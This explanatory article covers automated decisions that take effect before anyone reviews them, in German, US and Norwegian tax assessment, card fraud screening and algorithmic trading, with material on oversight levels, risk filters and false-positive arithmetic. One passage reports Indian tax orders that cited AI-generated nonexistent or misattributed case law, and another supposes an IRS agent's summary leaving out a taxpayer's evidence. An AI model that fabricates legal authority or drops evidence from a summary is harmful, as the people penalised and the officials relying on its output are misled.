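# Automated decisions with notice but no human review in tax assessment, fraud screening and trading

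## What it means for a system to decide and people only to be told

Software makes a notify-only decision and puts it into effect without anyone's approval, and people learn of it afterwards. Tax authorities use such software to set what a person owes, banks use it to refuse payments that look fraudulent, and trading firms use it to send orders to an exchange. The operator is the authority or firm that runs the system. The affected person is the taxpayer, customer, claimant or trading counterparty on whom the decision falls.

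In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, a taxpayer files an income tax return and receives a binding assessment some weeks later. In 2025, no official had worked on 18% of these assessments, according to state finance ministry figures in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026), a parliamentary paper on AI in the tax administration. Those cases had passed a risk filter, the rules or model that send some cases to an official and let the rest through. The Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025) reports that the share for Germany as a whole rose from 12.9% in 2022 to 16.7% in 2024.

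A customer taps a card in a shop, and the terminal shows that the bank has declined the payment. Before the bank decided, the card network computed a risk score. Visa's model weighs more than 500 attributes of each payment in about a millisecond, using up to two years of account history, according to Visa's *Risk Essentials*. The score goes to the bank that issued the card, which approves the payment, declines it or flags it for follow-up with the customer, according to a Visa press release in The Asian Banker (2024). Visa (2024) puts the volume at 65,000 scored payments a second, far too many for people to review first.

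In trading, when public news changes what a share is worth, every price already posted for it is out of date, and the first algorithm to reach the exchange can trade at an old price before the trader who posted it withdraws it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls this sniping. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found about one such race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, London's index of large companies, and these races made up about a fifth of trading volume. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the firm's staff see the result when it is over.

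### The ten levels

The usual scale for comparing such arrangements comes from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated them in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, in roughly these terms:

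| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing; the human takes all decisions and actions |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then necessarily informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
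| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

Notify-only decisions belong at level 7. In tax assessment, for example, level 5 software works out the tax, but an official has to release the result. At level 6, the result goes out at a set time, such as midnight, unless an official stops it. At level 7, the result goes out automatically, and the taxpayer is always told afterwards. At level 8, the system records the action but sends no message, as when a customer's card stops working and they have to ring the bank to learn why. At level 9, the software's own criteria determine whether anyone is told of the action at all.

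A level 6 system can turn into a level 7 system without any change to its design if the veto window closes before a person can read the case. When trading systems race to act first, any window long enough to use would make the system too slow to win.

The 2000 restatement also split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This split is useful for card payments, where the network analyses the information and the bank's software chooses the action. A payment may be wrongly declined because of a bad score from the network or a badly set cut-off at the bank, so a customer who complains to one of them may be complaining to the wrong one.

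Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the scale because it has a single dimension, so that more automation always implies less human control. He argues that designers can often provide plenty of both. He accepts nearly full automation where a person has no time to act, as with airbags and pacemakers, but wants careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use for those cases. His objection is relevant here because two systems at level 7 can differ greatly in how much control people have over them, depending on the limits staff set beforehand, how quickly staff can stop the system and what records it keeps. But the level still determines whether anyone can refuse a decision before it takes effect, and at level 7 nobody can.

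### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) locate the important break on the scale between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the person is a gate, and the process produces no decision without their contribution. At level 6 the person is a switch, and the process runs to its end unless they stop or divert it. An arrangement with a gate has a human in the loop, and one with only a switch has a human on the loop. For Baum and Laux, the person's causal role changes in kind between these levels, although the scale presents the step as one more increment of machine authority.

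A person is a gate if decisions can't go out without their approval, however little effort they put into giving it. An official who must click "approve" on every case is a gate even if they don't read the cases, though how much such an official catches is a separate matter. A supervisor who watches a screen closely all day and never intervenes is not a gate, because every decision would have gone out anyway.

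The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a vehicle that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to interfere. Human involvement also varies within a tax office. Officials in Baden-Württemberg had some part in 82% of income tax cases in 2025, so the process as a whole involves people, but that is irrelevant to a taxpayer whose case was among the other 18%.

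Baum and Laux distinguish three times at which a person can intervene in an automated system. Synchronous intervention happens during the decision, while someone watches in real time and can step in. Asynchronous intervention happens afterwards, when someone reads the logs or runs an audit, then adjusts the settings or has a model retrained. This changes later decisions but not the one already made. Anticipatory intervention happens in advance, through limits on what the system may do. For example, nobody can correct emergency braking as it happens, but a person can set the distance at which it triggers. Baum and Laux count such a limit as human involvement only if people can revise it in light of how the system behaves; otherwise it is just part of the design.

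An intervention is synchronous if it can come before the output takes effect, however long that takes. If a tax office computes ten thousand assessments overnight and holds them for a day so that an official can pull any of them, it allows synchronous intervention. A long wait does not by itself give anyone that chance. Income tax cases in Baden-Württemberg took 50 days on average in 2024, according to the Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025), and a return can wait that long without an official opening it. Trades happen too fast for anyone to review them first, whereas tax offices forgo review because they choose to use officials' time elsewhere.

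No person takes part in an individual notify-only decision as it is made. A trader watching a live dashboard can stop an algorithm from sending more orders, but can't stop the order that has just gone through. People can control individual decisions only by reviewing them afterwards or setting limits in advance, such as a maximum order size or a rule that sends any refund above a certain amount to an official.

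European financial regulation draws a similar line. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, issued a briefing on supervising algorithmic trading, which the law firm Macfarlanes has summarised. Trading counts as algorithmic when software determines details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with limited or no human intervention, even if the firm's staff control the overall process and its risks. The definition excludes software that only routes orders to a venue.

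### What a message can still change

A message that arrives after a decision has taken effect cannot prevent that decision. It can lead someone to correct the process for later cases, or lead the operator to reverse the outcome by making a new decision.

Reversing a wrong decision and correcting the rule behind it are independent of each other. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, a 2026 paper, gives a six-level ranking of the ways people can intervene in a system that decides case by case. Near the bottom, a person rejects or modifies the decision in the current case. Further up, a person changes parameters or rules for certain types of future case, and at the top, a person handles several interdependent cases while aware of the side effects. A tax office that amends one wrong bill, which is near the bottom of the ranking, may leave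 the faulty rule running, and an office that repairs the rule, which is near the top, may leave last month's wrong bills in place.

How much an operator can reverse depends on the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the need for approval as a matter of design and reversibility as a property of the action. Adding an approver would not make a completed trade easier to reverse, and removing the official from tax assessment does not make a bill harder to amend. Shneiderman notes that high-frequency trading algorithms have caused billions of dollars of losses within minutes in sudden collapses called flash crashes, but that market managers with adequate trade logs can often repair the damage. Still, reversal rarely restores everything; a refund, for example, does not undo a loan that a taxpayer took out to pay a wrong bill.

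### Who is told

Sheridan and Verplank were concerned with a person controlling a vehicle, so "the human" in their scale is both told what the computer did and able to act on it. In tax, fraud screening and trading, different people usually fill these two roles. The affected person receives a notice of the decision, while the operator's staff receive an alert that something may be wrong.

The affected person knows the facts of her case, for instance that she really did buy a washing machine at midnight. She can contest only that case, by making an objection, which asks the operator to reconsider, or in some matters by going to court. She cannot stop the system or see whether a thousand other customers met the same refusal. Staff can see that, and they can change the settings or use a kill switch, which stops the system and cancels its outstanding actions at once. But staff cannot tell from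 a sudden jump in declined payments whether this customer's payment was honest.

One decision can therefore sit at different levels of the scale, depending on who is being told. For the customer at the till, a declined card is level 7, because the terminal always shows the refusal. For the bank's staff, it may be level 8, if they can look it up in a log, or level 9, if monitoring software raises an alert only when its own conditions are met. An operator that describes its system as "notify-only" should be able to say who gets the notifications, because customers may get them reliably while staff get almost none.

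A notice may also state what a taxpayer owes without disclosing that no official read her return. Members of Baden-Württemberg's parliament asked whether taxpayers learn that software alone handled their return. According to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the ministry pointed to general data protection information on the tax offices' websites and added that the law does not provide for consent. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions.

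### Thresholds, false positives and kinds of software

A threshold is the score or amount at which a system changes its action, such as the risk score above which a bank's software declines a payment. A false positive is a legitimate case that the system treats as wrongful. Because fraud is rare, false positives can outnumber the frauds caught even when the software declines only a small share of legitimate payments. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 out of 100,000 card payments are fraudulent, and that the software declines 80 of them along with 1% of the legitimate payments, or 999. Of the 1,079 declined payments, 93% were legitimate. A higher threshold would spare many of those customers but let more fraud through.

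Crossing a threshold has different consequences in different systems. In card screening, the software acts against the customer when the score is high. In the tax system, a return that looks risky leaves the automatic path and goes to an official, so a false positive takes up the official's time and may cause a delay. The mistakes that nobody reviews are among the returns that the filter let through.

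The software may be rule-based or learned. In a rule-based system, people write the conditions, for example that a return claiming more than a set amount for travel goes to an official. In a learned system, which uses machine learning, a model derives its own weighting of many attributes from past cases. Visa's risk score is learned, but Baden-Württemberg's tax filter is not. Members of parliament who asked about the filter had understood the finance minister to say that AI systems were processing 18% of returns. The ministry replied that it used no AI in automated assessment and that 18% was the share of all cases handled without an official. Trading uses both kinds of software. ESMA refers to the extended use of AI in trading, while the fastest firms put their logic directly onto specialised chips. The record time from the last piece of market data to the start of the order is 13.9 billionths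 of a second, according to *Exstill* (2026). A language model in a simulated trading test took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per decision, at least 70,000 times as long as a ten-microsecond race.

Rule-based software and learned models can both run at level 7, but their mistakes are found differently. Staff can read a faulty rule and see which cases it affected, whereas a fault in a learned model may show only in the pattern of its results.

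| | Tax assessment | Card fraud screening | Algorithmic trading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What takes effect | A binding bill or refund | A declined payment | An order that others can trade against |
| How fast | 50 days on average for all income tax cases in Baden-Württemberg (2024) | About a millisecond for the risk score | 5 to 10 microseconds for a typical race |
| Who is told | The taxpayer, by the assessment; officials, if they look or a check raises an alert | The customer, at the terminal; bank staff, through logs and alerts | The counterparty, by a trade confirmation; the firm's staff, through live monitoring and alerts |
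| What can still be undone | The bill, which an official can amend, with a refund of any overpayment | The block on the card, but not the missed purchase | Orders not yet filled; a completed trade usually stands unless the exchange cancels it |

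## How tax is assessed without an official

A German taxpayer learns of a fully automated assessment when it is already binding. An American may get a bill that is already in effect or a proposal she can dispute first, depending on the kind of mistake the software has found. A Norwegian sees the figures in advance and can accept them by doing nothing. In all three countries, the software mostly applies fixed rules. Tax authorities use machine-learning models mainly to find suspicious returns, and in 2026 several came under pressure to disclose how much they let these models do.

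### One German return, from filing to assessment

A hypothetical nurse in Stuttgart has one employer, public health insurance and a long drive to work. By the end of February, her employer has reported last year's wages and the tax it withheld to the tax administration, and her insurer has reported her contributions. Section 93c of the Fiscal Code, the statute that governs German tax procedure, requires them to do this and to tell her what they sent. When she files through ELSTER, the administration's online portal, she can leave the fields for wages and contributions blank, and under section 150(7) the reported figures count as her own statements unless she enters different ones.

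This saves her some typing, but she has to catch her employer's mistakes herself. If the employer reported €2,000 too much and she doesn't compare the figure with her payslips, the error becomes part of her return. A later comparison doesn't reveal it, because the return and the employer's data agree.

She does have to enter what no third party has reported, such as the distance to the hospital and the number of days she drove there. Software links her return to the reported data through her tax identification number and compares the two. If she has replaced the reported wage with a lower one, an official has reason to look at the case.

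The risk filter then runs. In Baden-Württemberg it consists of written rules, which are secret. A hypothetical rule might send a return to an official if commuting costs have risen by half while the taxpayer's address and employer have stayed the same. When a rule is triggered, it usually produces a remark about one entry, and the official can deal with that entry without going through the rest of the return. In this example, the official might check only the commuting distance.

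If a case doesn't require an official, the software calculates the tax and issues the assessment. Section 155(4) of *The Fiscal Code of Germany* permits this using information the authority holds and information the taxpayer has supplied. Under the same provision, software may also correct, amend or cancel an assessment, so the nurse's bill could go up and come down again without anyone at the tax office working on it.

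Software can also attach standard reservations that the finance ministries have ordered for a whole group of cases. For example, if the Federal Constitutional Court is considering whether a tax rule is valid, Section 165 lets the tax office assess the tax provisionally on that point, and software can add the reservation to every assessment the rule affects. If the court finds the rule invalid, the office can amend those assessments, even if nobody objected to them.

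When no official decides an assessment, the law has to specify when the decision is made. Under section 155(4), this is when automated processing ends. The timing can matter years later, because the tax office's power to reopen a final assessment depends partly on whether a fact came to light only after that moment. In Australia, by contrast, a taxpayer and the tax office had to litigate whether an automated letter was a decision at all.

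The nurse then receives her notice. Section 157 requires it to state the type and amount of the tax, who owes it and how to object, but not that software alone handled the return.

### The safeguards around the risk filter

Since 2017, section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code has expressly allowed tax offices to use automated risk filters to decide which returns need further investigation, with an eye to the cost of that work. The section sets four minimum conditions:

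- The filter must send a sufficient number of cases, chosen at random, to officials for full review.
- Officials must examine the cases that the filter picks out as needing review.
- Officials must be able to pull cases for full review on their own initiative.
- The authority must check regularly whether the filter achieves its aims.

Random selection reveals the most about what the filter misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200,000 returns a year would pass the filter, and that officials fully review 2,000 of them, chosen at random. If they find a mistake of more than €100 in 60 returns, the error rate is about 3%, and the office can estimate that 6,000 of the 200,000 contain such a mistake. Because of chance in the draw, the true number could plausibly be between 4,500 and 7,500. With a sample of only 200, the range would be about three times as wide. Section 88(5) gives no figure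 for a "sufficient" number, so an office could satisfy its wording with a sample too small to estimate the error rate precisely.

Officials also have to review each randomly selected return in full, because an official who looked only at the entries the filter usually marks would miss the same mistakes as the filter. Full random review also acts as a deterrent, since a tax adviser who files hundreds of returns a year can work out roughly which claims prompt questions from the office but can't predict a random draw.

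Officials' power to pull cases for review is probably the weaker protection. An official who has never opened the nurse's return needs some other reason to suspect it, such as last year's file or information from a colleague who audits the hospital. The duty to check the filter regularly is also loosely defined, because section 88(5) sets no interval and names no outside body to do it.

The authorities are not allowed to publish details of the filter if doing so could endanger the uniformity and lawfulness of taxation. The reason is sound, because a published rule that sends travel claims above a certain amount to an official would lead many taxpayers to claim just below that amount. But secrecy means that taxpayers and researchers can't test whether the filter sends some groups to officials more often than others.

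A taxpayer can have an official handle her return instead of leaving it to automated processing. Section 150(7) requires the return to include a field where she can enter anything she thinks calls for an official, and under section 155(4) an entry there is cause for personal handling. She might explain an unusual expense or disclose that she has interpreted the law differently from the tax office. The field helps only a taxpayer who knows before filing that her case is unusual, and an entry that adds nothing still takes up an official's time.

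### How many German returns no official handles

osna.fm's *Tax Return Processing Delays Rise in Germany, Prompting Calls for Judicial Reform* puts the share at just under 22% in 2024, higher than the Bundestag's 16.7% for that year, and at nearly 23% in 2025. This source is more recent but less direct, because it relays an article in the magazine Focus about an evaluation by the Federal Association of Taxpayers, which polls the 16 state finance ministries every year.

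The two figures for 2024 can't describe the same set of returns. They may cover different kinds of taxpayer, or one may be an average of the states' own percentages, but osna.fm gives no definition. The safest reading is that the share rose by about one percentage point between 2024 and 2025. Comparing the 16.7% with the 23% would suggest a jump that neither source reports. By either count, officials were still involved in more than three quarters of returns.

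Automation hasn't noticeably shortened the average wait. According to osna.fm, six states processed returns faster in 2025 than the year before, while the others stayed level or took one to six days longer. Hesse was quickest at 41.1 days and Bremen slowest at 56.15. Berlin and Saxony finished employees' returns in under 40 days on average, but no state did so for the self-employed. Processing one more return in a hundred automatically changes the workload only slightly, and the returns left to officials are likely harder.

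### Two kinds of letter from the IRS

In the United States, a taxpayer's chance to respond depends on whether her return breaks a fixed rule or disagrees with someone else's figures.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can send a math error notice when a return breaks a fixed rule. Besides arithmetic mistakes, section 6213 of the Internal Revenue Code covers a figure from the wrong line of a tax table, entries that contradict each other, a credit above its legal maximum and a missing Social Security number. For any of these, the IRS may change the return and assess the extra tax before the taxpayer has had a chance to respond.

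Suppose a father claims a $2,000 credit for his daughter but leaves out her Social Security number, and his return shows nothing left to pay. The IRS removes the credit and sends him a notice that he owes $2,000. He has 60 days from the date the IRS sent the notice to request an "abatement", the removal of the extra tax. The IRS can't seize his wages or bank account during those 60 days, and if he asks in time, it must cancel the assessment. To deny him the credit after that, it must send a notice of deficiency, which gives him 90 days to petition the US Tax Court, where he can dispute the tax without paying it first.

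If he lets the 60 days pass, the assessment stands and he loses that route to the Tax Court. He would ordinarily have to pay the $2,000 and then claim it back, if necessary by suing in another federal court. A one-line request sent within the 60 days is enough to undo the assessment, even without evidence. Evidence sent after the deadline may persuade the IRS to correct the bill, but it does not restore the right he lost.

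The checks behind these notices are rules that test whether a number is present and whether a sum is correct. IRS staff still handle some of the corrections on screen, so a person may have seen a return that led to a math error notice. Only corrections made by software alone are notify-only decisions, but in either case the taxpayer learns of the change after it has taken effect.

The IRS sends an underreporter notice, called a CP2000, when a return disagrees with what employers, banks or brokers have reported. Rule-based software compares the two sets of figures after filing, and IRS staff usually screen the mismatches. The notice only proposes a change, listing the extra tax, interest and any penalty, and the taxpayer generally has 30 days to agree or explain. For instance, a bank may have reported her brother's interest under her taxpayer number, and she can point this out before the IRS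 assesses any tax. If she doesn't answer or fails to convince the IRS, it sends a notice of deficiency, which starts the 90-day period for petitioning the Tax Court. The IRS then assesses the tax only if she lets that period pass as well.

The extra steps make sense for a mismatch because it shows only that the taxpayer or the bank is wrong, whereas a sum that doesn't add up is wrong whoever checks it. Over the years, Congress has blurred this distinction by grouping with arithmetic errors some that the IRS finds by checking government databases, which can be out of date.

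On the ten-level scale, a math error correction that software makes alone is at level 7. The underreporter notice is closer to level 6, except that the taxpayer rather than an official has the veto period, and her objection sends the case to IRS staff instead of ending it.

### Returns that silence completes

Norway lets most people respond before their tax is calculated. Each spring, its tax administration sends employees and pensioners a return that software has filled in by rule with data from employers, banks and others. Anyone who agrees with the figures need not do anything, and the return legally counts as filed once the deadline passes, normally at the end of April. The administration then calculates the tax and sends a settlement notice.

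The taxpayer remains responsible for anything the draft return leaves out, such as unreported taxable rent from a flat. Her silence is also poor evidence that the figures are right, because she may have checked every line against her own papers or only glanced at the total. A tax administration that counted unchanged returns as correct would therefore overestimate the accuracy of its data.

In Germany, businesses calculate some taxes themselves, such as value added tax. Under section 168 of *The Fiscal Code of Germany*, the return they file counts as an assessment, so no separate one is needed, though the authority can still review it. If the return lowers the tax payable or leads to a refund, it counts as an assessment only once the authority agrees. The agreement needs no particular form, so paying the refund can count as agreement.

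| | German automated assessment | US math error notice | US underreporter notice | Norwegian prefilled return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the taxpayer learns of the result | After it takes effect | After it takes effect | Before it takes effect | Before it takes effect |
| What silence leads to | The assessment becomes final | The assessment stands and the ordinary route to the Tax Court closes | A notice of deficiency, then an assessment | The return counts as filed |
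| What kind of software | Written rules in Baden-Württemberg | Written rules | Written rules, usually with screening by staff | Written rules |

### Where tax authorities draw the line on AI

None of these procedures requires machine learning. A tax authority can therefore send tens of thousands of automated letters and truthfully say that AI does not decide what people owe.

In November 2026, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) denied using AI to make compliance decisions or determine a taxpayer's obligations (Santhebennur, 2026, *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*). A tax specialist had questioned how the office could issue more than 84,000 director penalty notices in the 2024–25 financial year, or about 230 a day. Such a notice tells a company director that the office can pursue them personally for the company's unpaid taxes or compulsory pension contributions.

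A simple rule that looks for overdue balances could generate that many notices, so the number doesn't contradict the denial. But the denial doesn't establish that a person looked at each case. Santhebennur also reports that Jeremy Hirschhorn, a second commissioner at the ATO, told a parliamentary committee that the office had used what people would describe as AI for decades, though separately from its data matching. The committee was asking about alleged failures in that matching, which had led to letters about unpaid pension contributions. By the ATO's account, people and conventional software determine what taxpayers owe, and the office uses learned models for other work. A director who gets a letter because of a bad match is no better off if conventional software made the match. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts, also ran on a fixed rule.

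The IRS uses learned models on tax returns but leaves the final judgement to a person. In *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, Bracken (2026) describes how machine-learning models pick out anomalous returns, which the agency then sorts into groups and compares with other data to see whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high. FedScoop reports that the agency also has a tool that assesses the output of several learned models and flags possible fraud for a person to review.

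The agency is now piloting an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, to handle the work after the learned models flag a return. Jim Clifford, the IRS director responsible for return integrity, told Bracken that the agent should read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and hand it to an employee for a decision. He gave no date for deployment.

In Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026), Kerry Thornhill questions how much that last step protects the taxpayer. She imagines a woman whose return the IRS holds for an identity check, and who sends in a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent's summary records only that she provided address documents. An employee working through a queue reads the summary and keeps the hold in place, and the woman can't know that nobody saw her employer's letter. Clifford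 doesn't say whether employees will get the original pages along with the summary. An employee who had only the summary would still make the decision, but software would have chosen what they saw. Employees may also come under more time pressure, because the IRS plans to use more AI and fewer human auditors, according to Money (2026).

The promise of a human decision also doesn't cover the wait before it. If the IRS holds a refund because a model flagged the return, the taxpayer is waiting for her money before an employee reviews the case. Clifford said the agency was 99% accurate at stopping identity theft refund fraud. Thornhill points out in a note for Contestability that it is unclear what that figure measures, and that it could be true even if many honest filers had their refunds held.

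The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, found that the agency had kept poor records of how it tests its more consequential systems. Its report is dated 24 September 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that of five AI uses, one had documents describing the testing procedures and four had no testing documents. IRS managers replied that they had checked the data but had not made documentation a priority. The auditors did not conclude that the four systems worked badly, but if one of them began flagging the wrong people, nobody could check test records to see whether staff should have expected it.

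Bracken reports that the IRS accepted the recommendations and promised impact assessments for the high-impact systems in use as of November 2026. The number of systems makes this a large job. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, more than half of them exempt from public reporting as sensitive or as research. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that there were hundreds by September 2026, some without a risk assessment. Pilots can also run with fewer checks than finished systems, because IRS policy lets an official certify a high-impact pilot to proceed without one or more of the minimum risk practices.

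In India, a customs official in Surat signed an order imposing a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on a trader for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown. After the Gujarat High Court dismissed the trader's appeal, the trader argued that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles cited in the order. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India* (Datta, 2026), the Supreme Court checked them one by one and found that some of the cases did not exist or had fake citations, and that others did not support the point for which the official had cited them.

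The judges set the penalty aside on 2 September 2026. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside ₹425-Crore Penalty* (2026) quotes their view that AI may serve as "training wheels" but should not have the pilot's seat. An officer of the same rank must now reconsider the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Top court sets aside ₹425-crore fine on Gujarat diamantaire* (2026). The Gujarat High Court dealt with a similar order, which a state tax officer admitted drafting with AI. Thyagarajan's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* reports that the court told the state's tax authorities to follow their instructions on AI strictly and warned officers of contempt proceedings.

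On 26 October 2026, the Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs, which runs India's customs and goods and services tax, issued an instruction on AI. *Algorithmic Justice In Tax Administration* (Verma, 2026) discusses the instruction in connection with tax adjudication and the confidentiality of taxpayers' data. The court cases concerned orders that Indian officers had signed but for which a learned model had supplied some of the legal reasoning. In German automated assessment, by contrast, written rules produce the result and no official signs it.

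The board published further guidance a day later. *CBIC issues GST clarifications to curb disputes, tighten adjudication* (Dey, 2026) reports that some orders had been vague or had ignored taxpayers' evidence, and that officers must now examine each case independently and give reasons for their findings. An officer who pastes in a judgment without opening it falls short of that duty, whether the citation came from a language model or a colleague's old order.

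## How fraud screening blocks a payment or a claim

A tax office can spend weeks on a return, but a bank has about a second to approve or refuse a card payment, so its software can use only the information it can look up in that time. A wrong refusal affects the customer at once, and the bank seldom finds out which of its refusals were wrong.

### One payment, from the order to the answer

A hypothetical customer in Lyon orders a €900 bicycle late one evening from an online shop she has never used. The shop's fraud software, or its payment processor's, may reject the order before it reaches any bank. Otherwise, the card network carries the payment request to the bank that issued her card. The network adds a risk score and can also refuse the payment, for instance under a rule the bank has asked it to apply or when the bank's systems are down. If the network does not refuse the payment, the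 bank decides whether to approve it.

The parties that screen a payment work from different data. The bank has the cardholder's full transaction history. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes not having that history as a serious handicap for anyone else trying to tell the cardholder's habits from a thief's. The shop knows what is in the basket and which device placed the order. The customer usually sees the same brief refusal whichever party blocked the payment.

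The answer normally comes back within a second or two. Passing messages between companies takes much of that time, so the bank's fraud check typically has a few hundred milliseconds at most.

The bank's software first turns the payment into features, quantities that compare it with past activity. One example in *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, is the number of transactions on the card in the last hour. For the bicycle, the features might include the price relative to the customer's usual spending and whether she has bought from this shop before. EU rules also let banks use the locations of payer and payee and any signs of malware, according to France's payment security observatory, OSMP (2025).

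Written rules and learned models then assess the features. A rule might catch any payment far above the customer's usual amounts, and staff can lift it for a customer who says she is going abroad. A learned model produces a score, often between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, one of the simpler models, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Boosted decision trees split payments by a series of yes-or-no conditions, and each new tree is trained to correct the earlier trees' errors. OSMP reports that neural networks perform less well in practice on this kind of data and are harder to explain.

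Rules remain useful alongside learned models. In 2017 and 2018 data from one contributor to OSMP's study, two learned models combined did little better than the rules alone. Adding the rules to the models raised the F-score from 40% to 60%. The F-score balances the share of fraud a system catches against the share of its alerts that are correct.

Because fraud is rare, developers often remove most of the legitimate payments from the training data. A model trained on half fraud and half legitimate payments will overstate the risk in ordinary traffic unless someone corrects for it, so a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of fraud. OSMP warns that the model may also fail to learn whole types of legitimate payment and then raise too many alerts.

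### From the score to an action

A score does nothing until the bank attaches actions to it. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes an arrangement with two thresholds. The software approves payments up to the lower threshold and blocks those from the upper one, and analysts review the cases in between. Many banks add an identity check that the customer completes herself. With invented thresholds, the result might look like this:

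| Score | Action | What the customer notices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.70 | Approve | The payment goes through |
| 0.70 to 0.89 | Extra identity check | A prompt in her banking app, or a one-time code |
| 0.90 to 0.96 | Hold | A delay while staff look at the payment or ask her about it |
| 0.97 and above | Decline | A refusal on the screen, perhaps with a text message from the bank |

If the bicycle order scores 0.80, the customer confirms it with her fingerprint and it goes through. If it scores 0.98, the system refuses it and notifies her. This refusal is a notify-only decision because no staff member has seen it. A hold also takes effect without anyone's approval, but staff can then settle the case.

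Holds suit payments that can wait, such as cheques, which already take days to clear. A card payment at a till has to be settled quickly, so banks often decline a suspicious one and text the customer to ask whether to allow a second attempt. French banks that blocked or delayed suspicious cheque deposits stopped 41% of the fraudulent ones in 2025, worth €158 million, according to OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026).

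### Why most blocked payments can be honest

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. Its model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good payments, half the rate in the earlier example. If the software blocks everything the model flags, it stops 800 fraudulent payments and 4,995 good ones. About 14% of the 5,795 blocked payments are fraudulent.

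The model wrongly blocks only one good payment in 200, but there are 999 good payments for every fraudulent one. Real fraud is rarer than that. OSMP puts it at 0.0337% of French card transactions in 2023, and at that rate about 5% of the same model's blocks would be correct. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that fraud affects about 1 in 10,000 payments of all kinds, and at that rate less than 2% of the blocks would be correct. For half of its blocks to be correct at the Irish rate, the model could wrongly block only about 80 good payments in a million.

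A bank can't judge its model only by the share of its blocks that are correct. If criminals move on to another bank, that share falls even though the model still catches the same proportion of the remaining fraud. OSMP says it would be a mistake to stop using the model for that reason, because its performance will recover when fraud picks up again.

Staff can change the balance of errors by moving the threshold. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same model:

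| Threshold | Frauds blocked | Frauds missed | Good payments blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 600 | 400 | 999 | 38% |
| Middle | 800 | 200 | 4,995 | 14% |
| Low | 900 | 100 | 19,980 | 4% |

A high threshold blocks relatively few good payments for each fraud it catches, because those frauds look least like ordinary payments. Lowering the threshold from high to middle blocks 20 more good payments for each extra fraud caught, and lowering it from middle to low blocks about 150 more for each.

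Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends on what each type of error costs. The average loss per case of UK card fraud was £158 in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which UK Finance, the banks' trade body, compiles from its members' data. If each blocked fraud saves that much, lowering the threshold from high to middle saves money only if blocking a good payment costs less than about £8, and the limit falls to about £1 for lowering it from middle to low.

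The two kinds of error also harm different people. UK Finance says that banks refund almost all card fraud, so a bank saves money when its software blocks a fraudulent payment. When the software blocks a legitimate payment, the customer loses the purchase and the shop loses the sale. A bank that counted only its own losses would set the blocking threshold too low for customers and shops.

### How an identity check changes the sums

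An extra identity check turns many false positives into short delays instead of blocked payments. Suppose the bank sends all 5,795 flagged payments to a check instead of declining them, and that 95% of honest customers pass it while 90% of fraudsters fail. About 4,745 good payments then go through after a short delay and only 250 still fail, but 80 of the 800 frauds also get through. The bank can then set a lower threshold, because a false positive usually delays the customer by only half a minute.

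In the EU, the check is called strong customer authentication. It requires two independent kinds of proof, such as having a phone and matching a fingerprint. It is the default for online payments, but those that look low-risk can be exempt. A score may therefore determine who can skip the check, as well as who is refused.

French figures suggest that banks choose these exemptions well. OSMP reports fraud rates by value for domestic online payments in 2025. Among payments that used 3-D Secure, the protocol that brings the cardholder's bank into the check, the rate was 0.06% with strong authentication and 0.03% without it. The rate was lower without it because banks skipped strong authentication for payments that were already safer. For payments that used neither 3-D Secure nor strong authentication, the rate was 0.13%.

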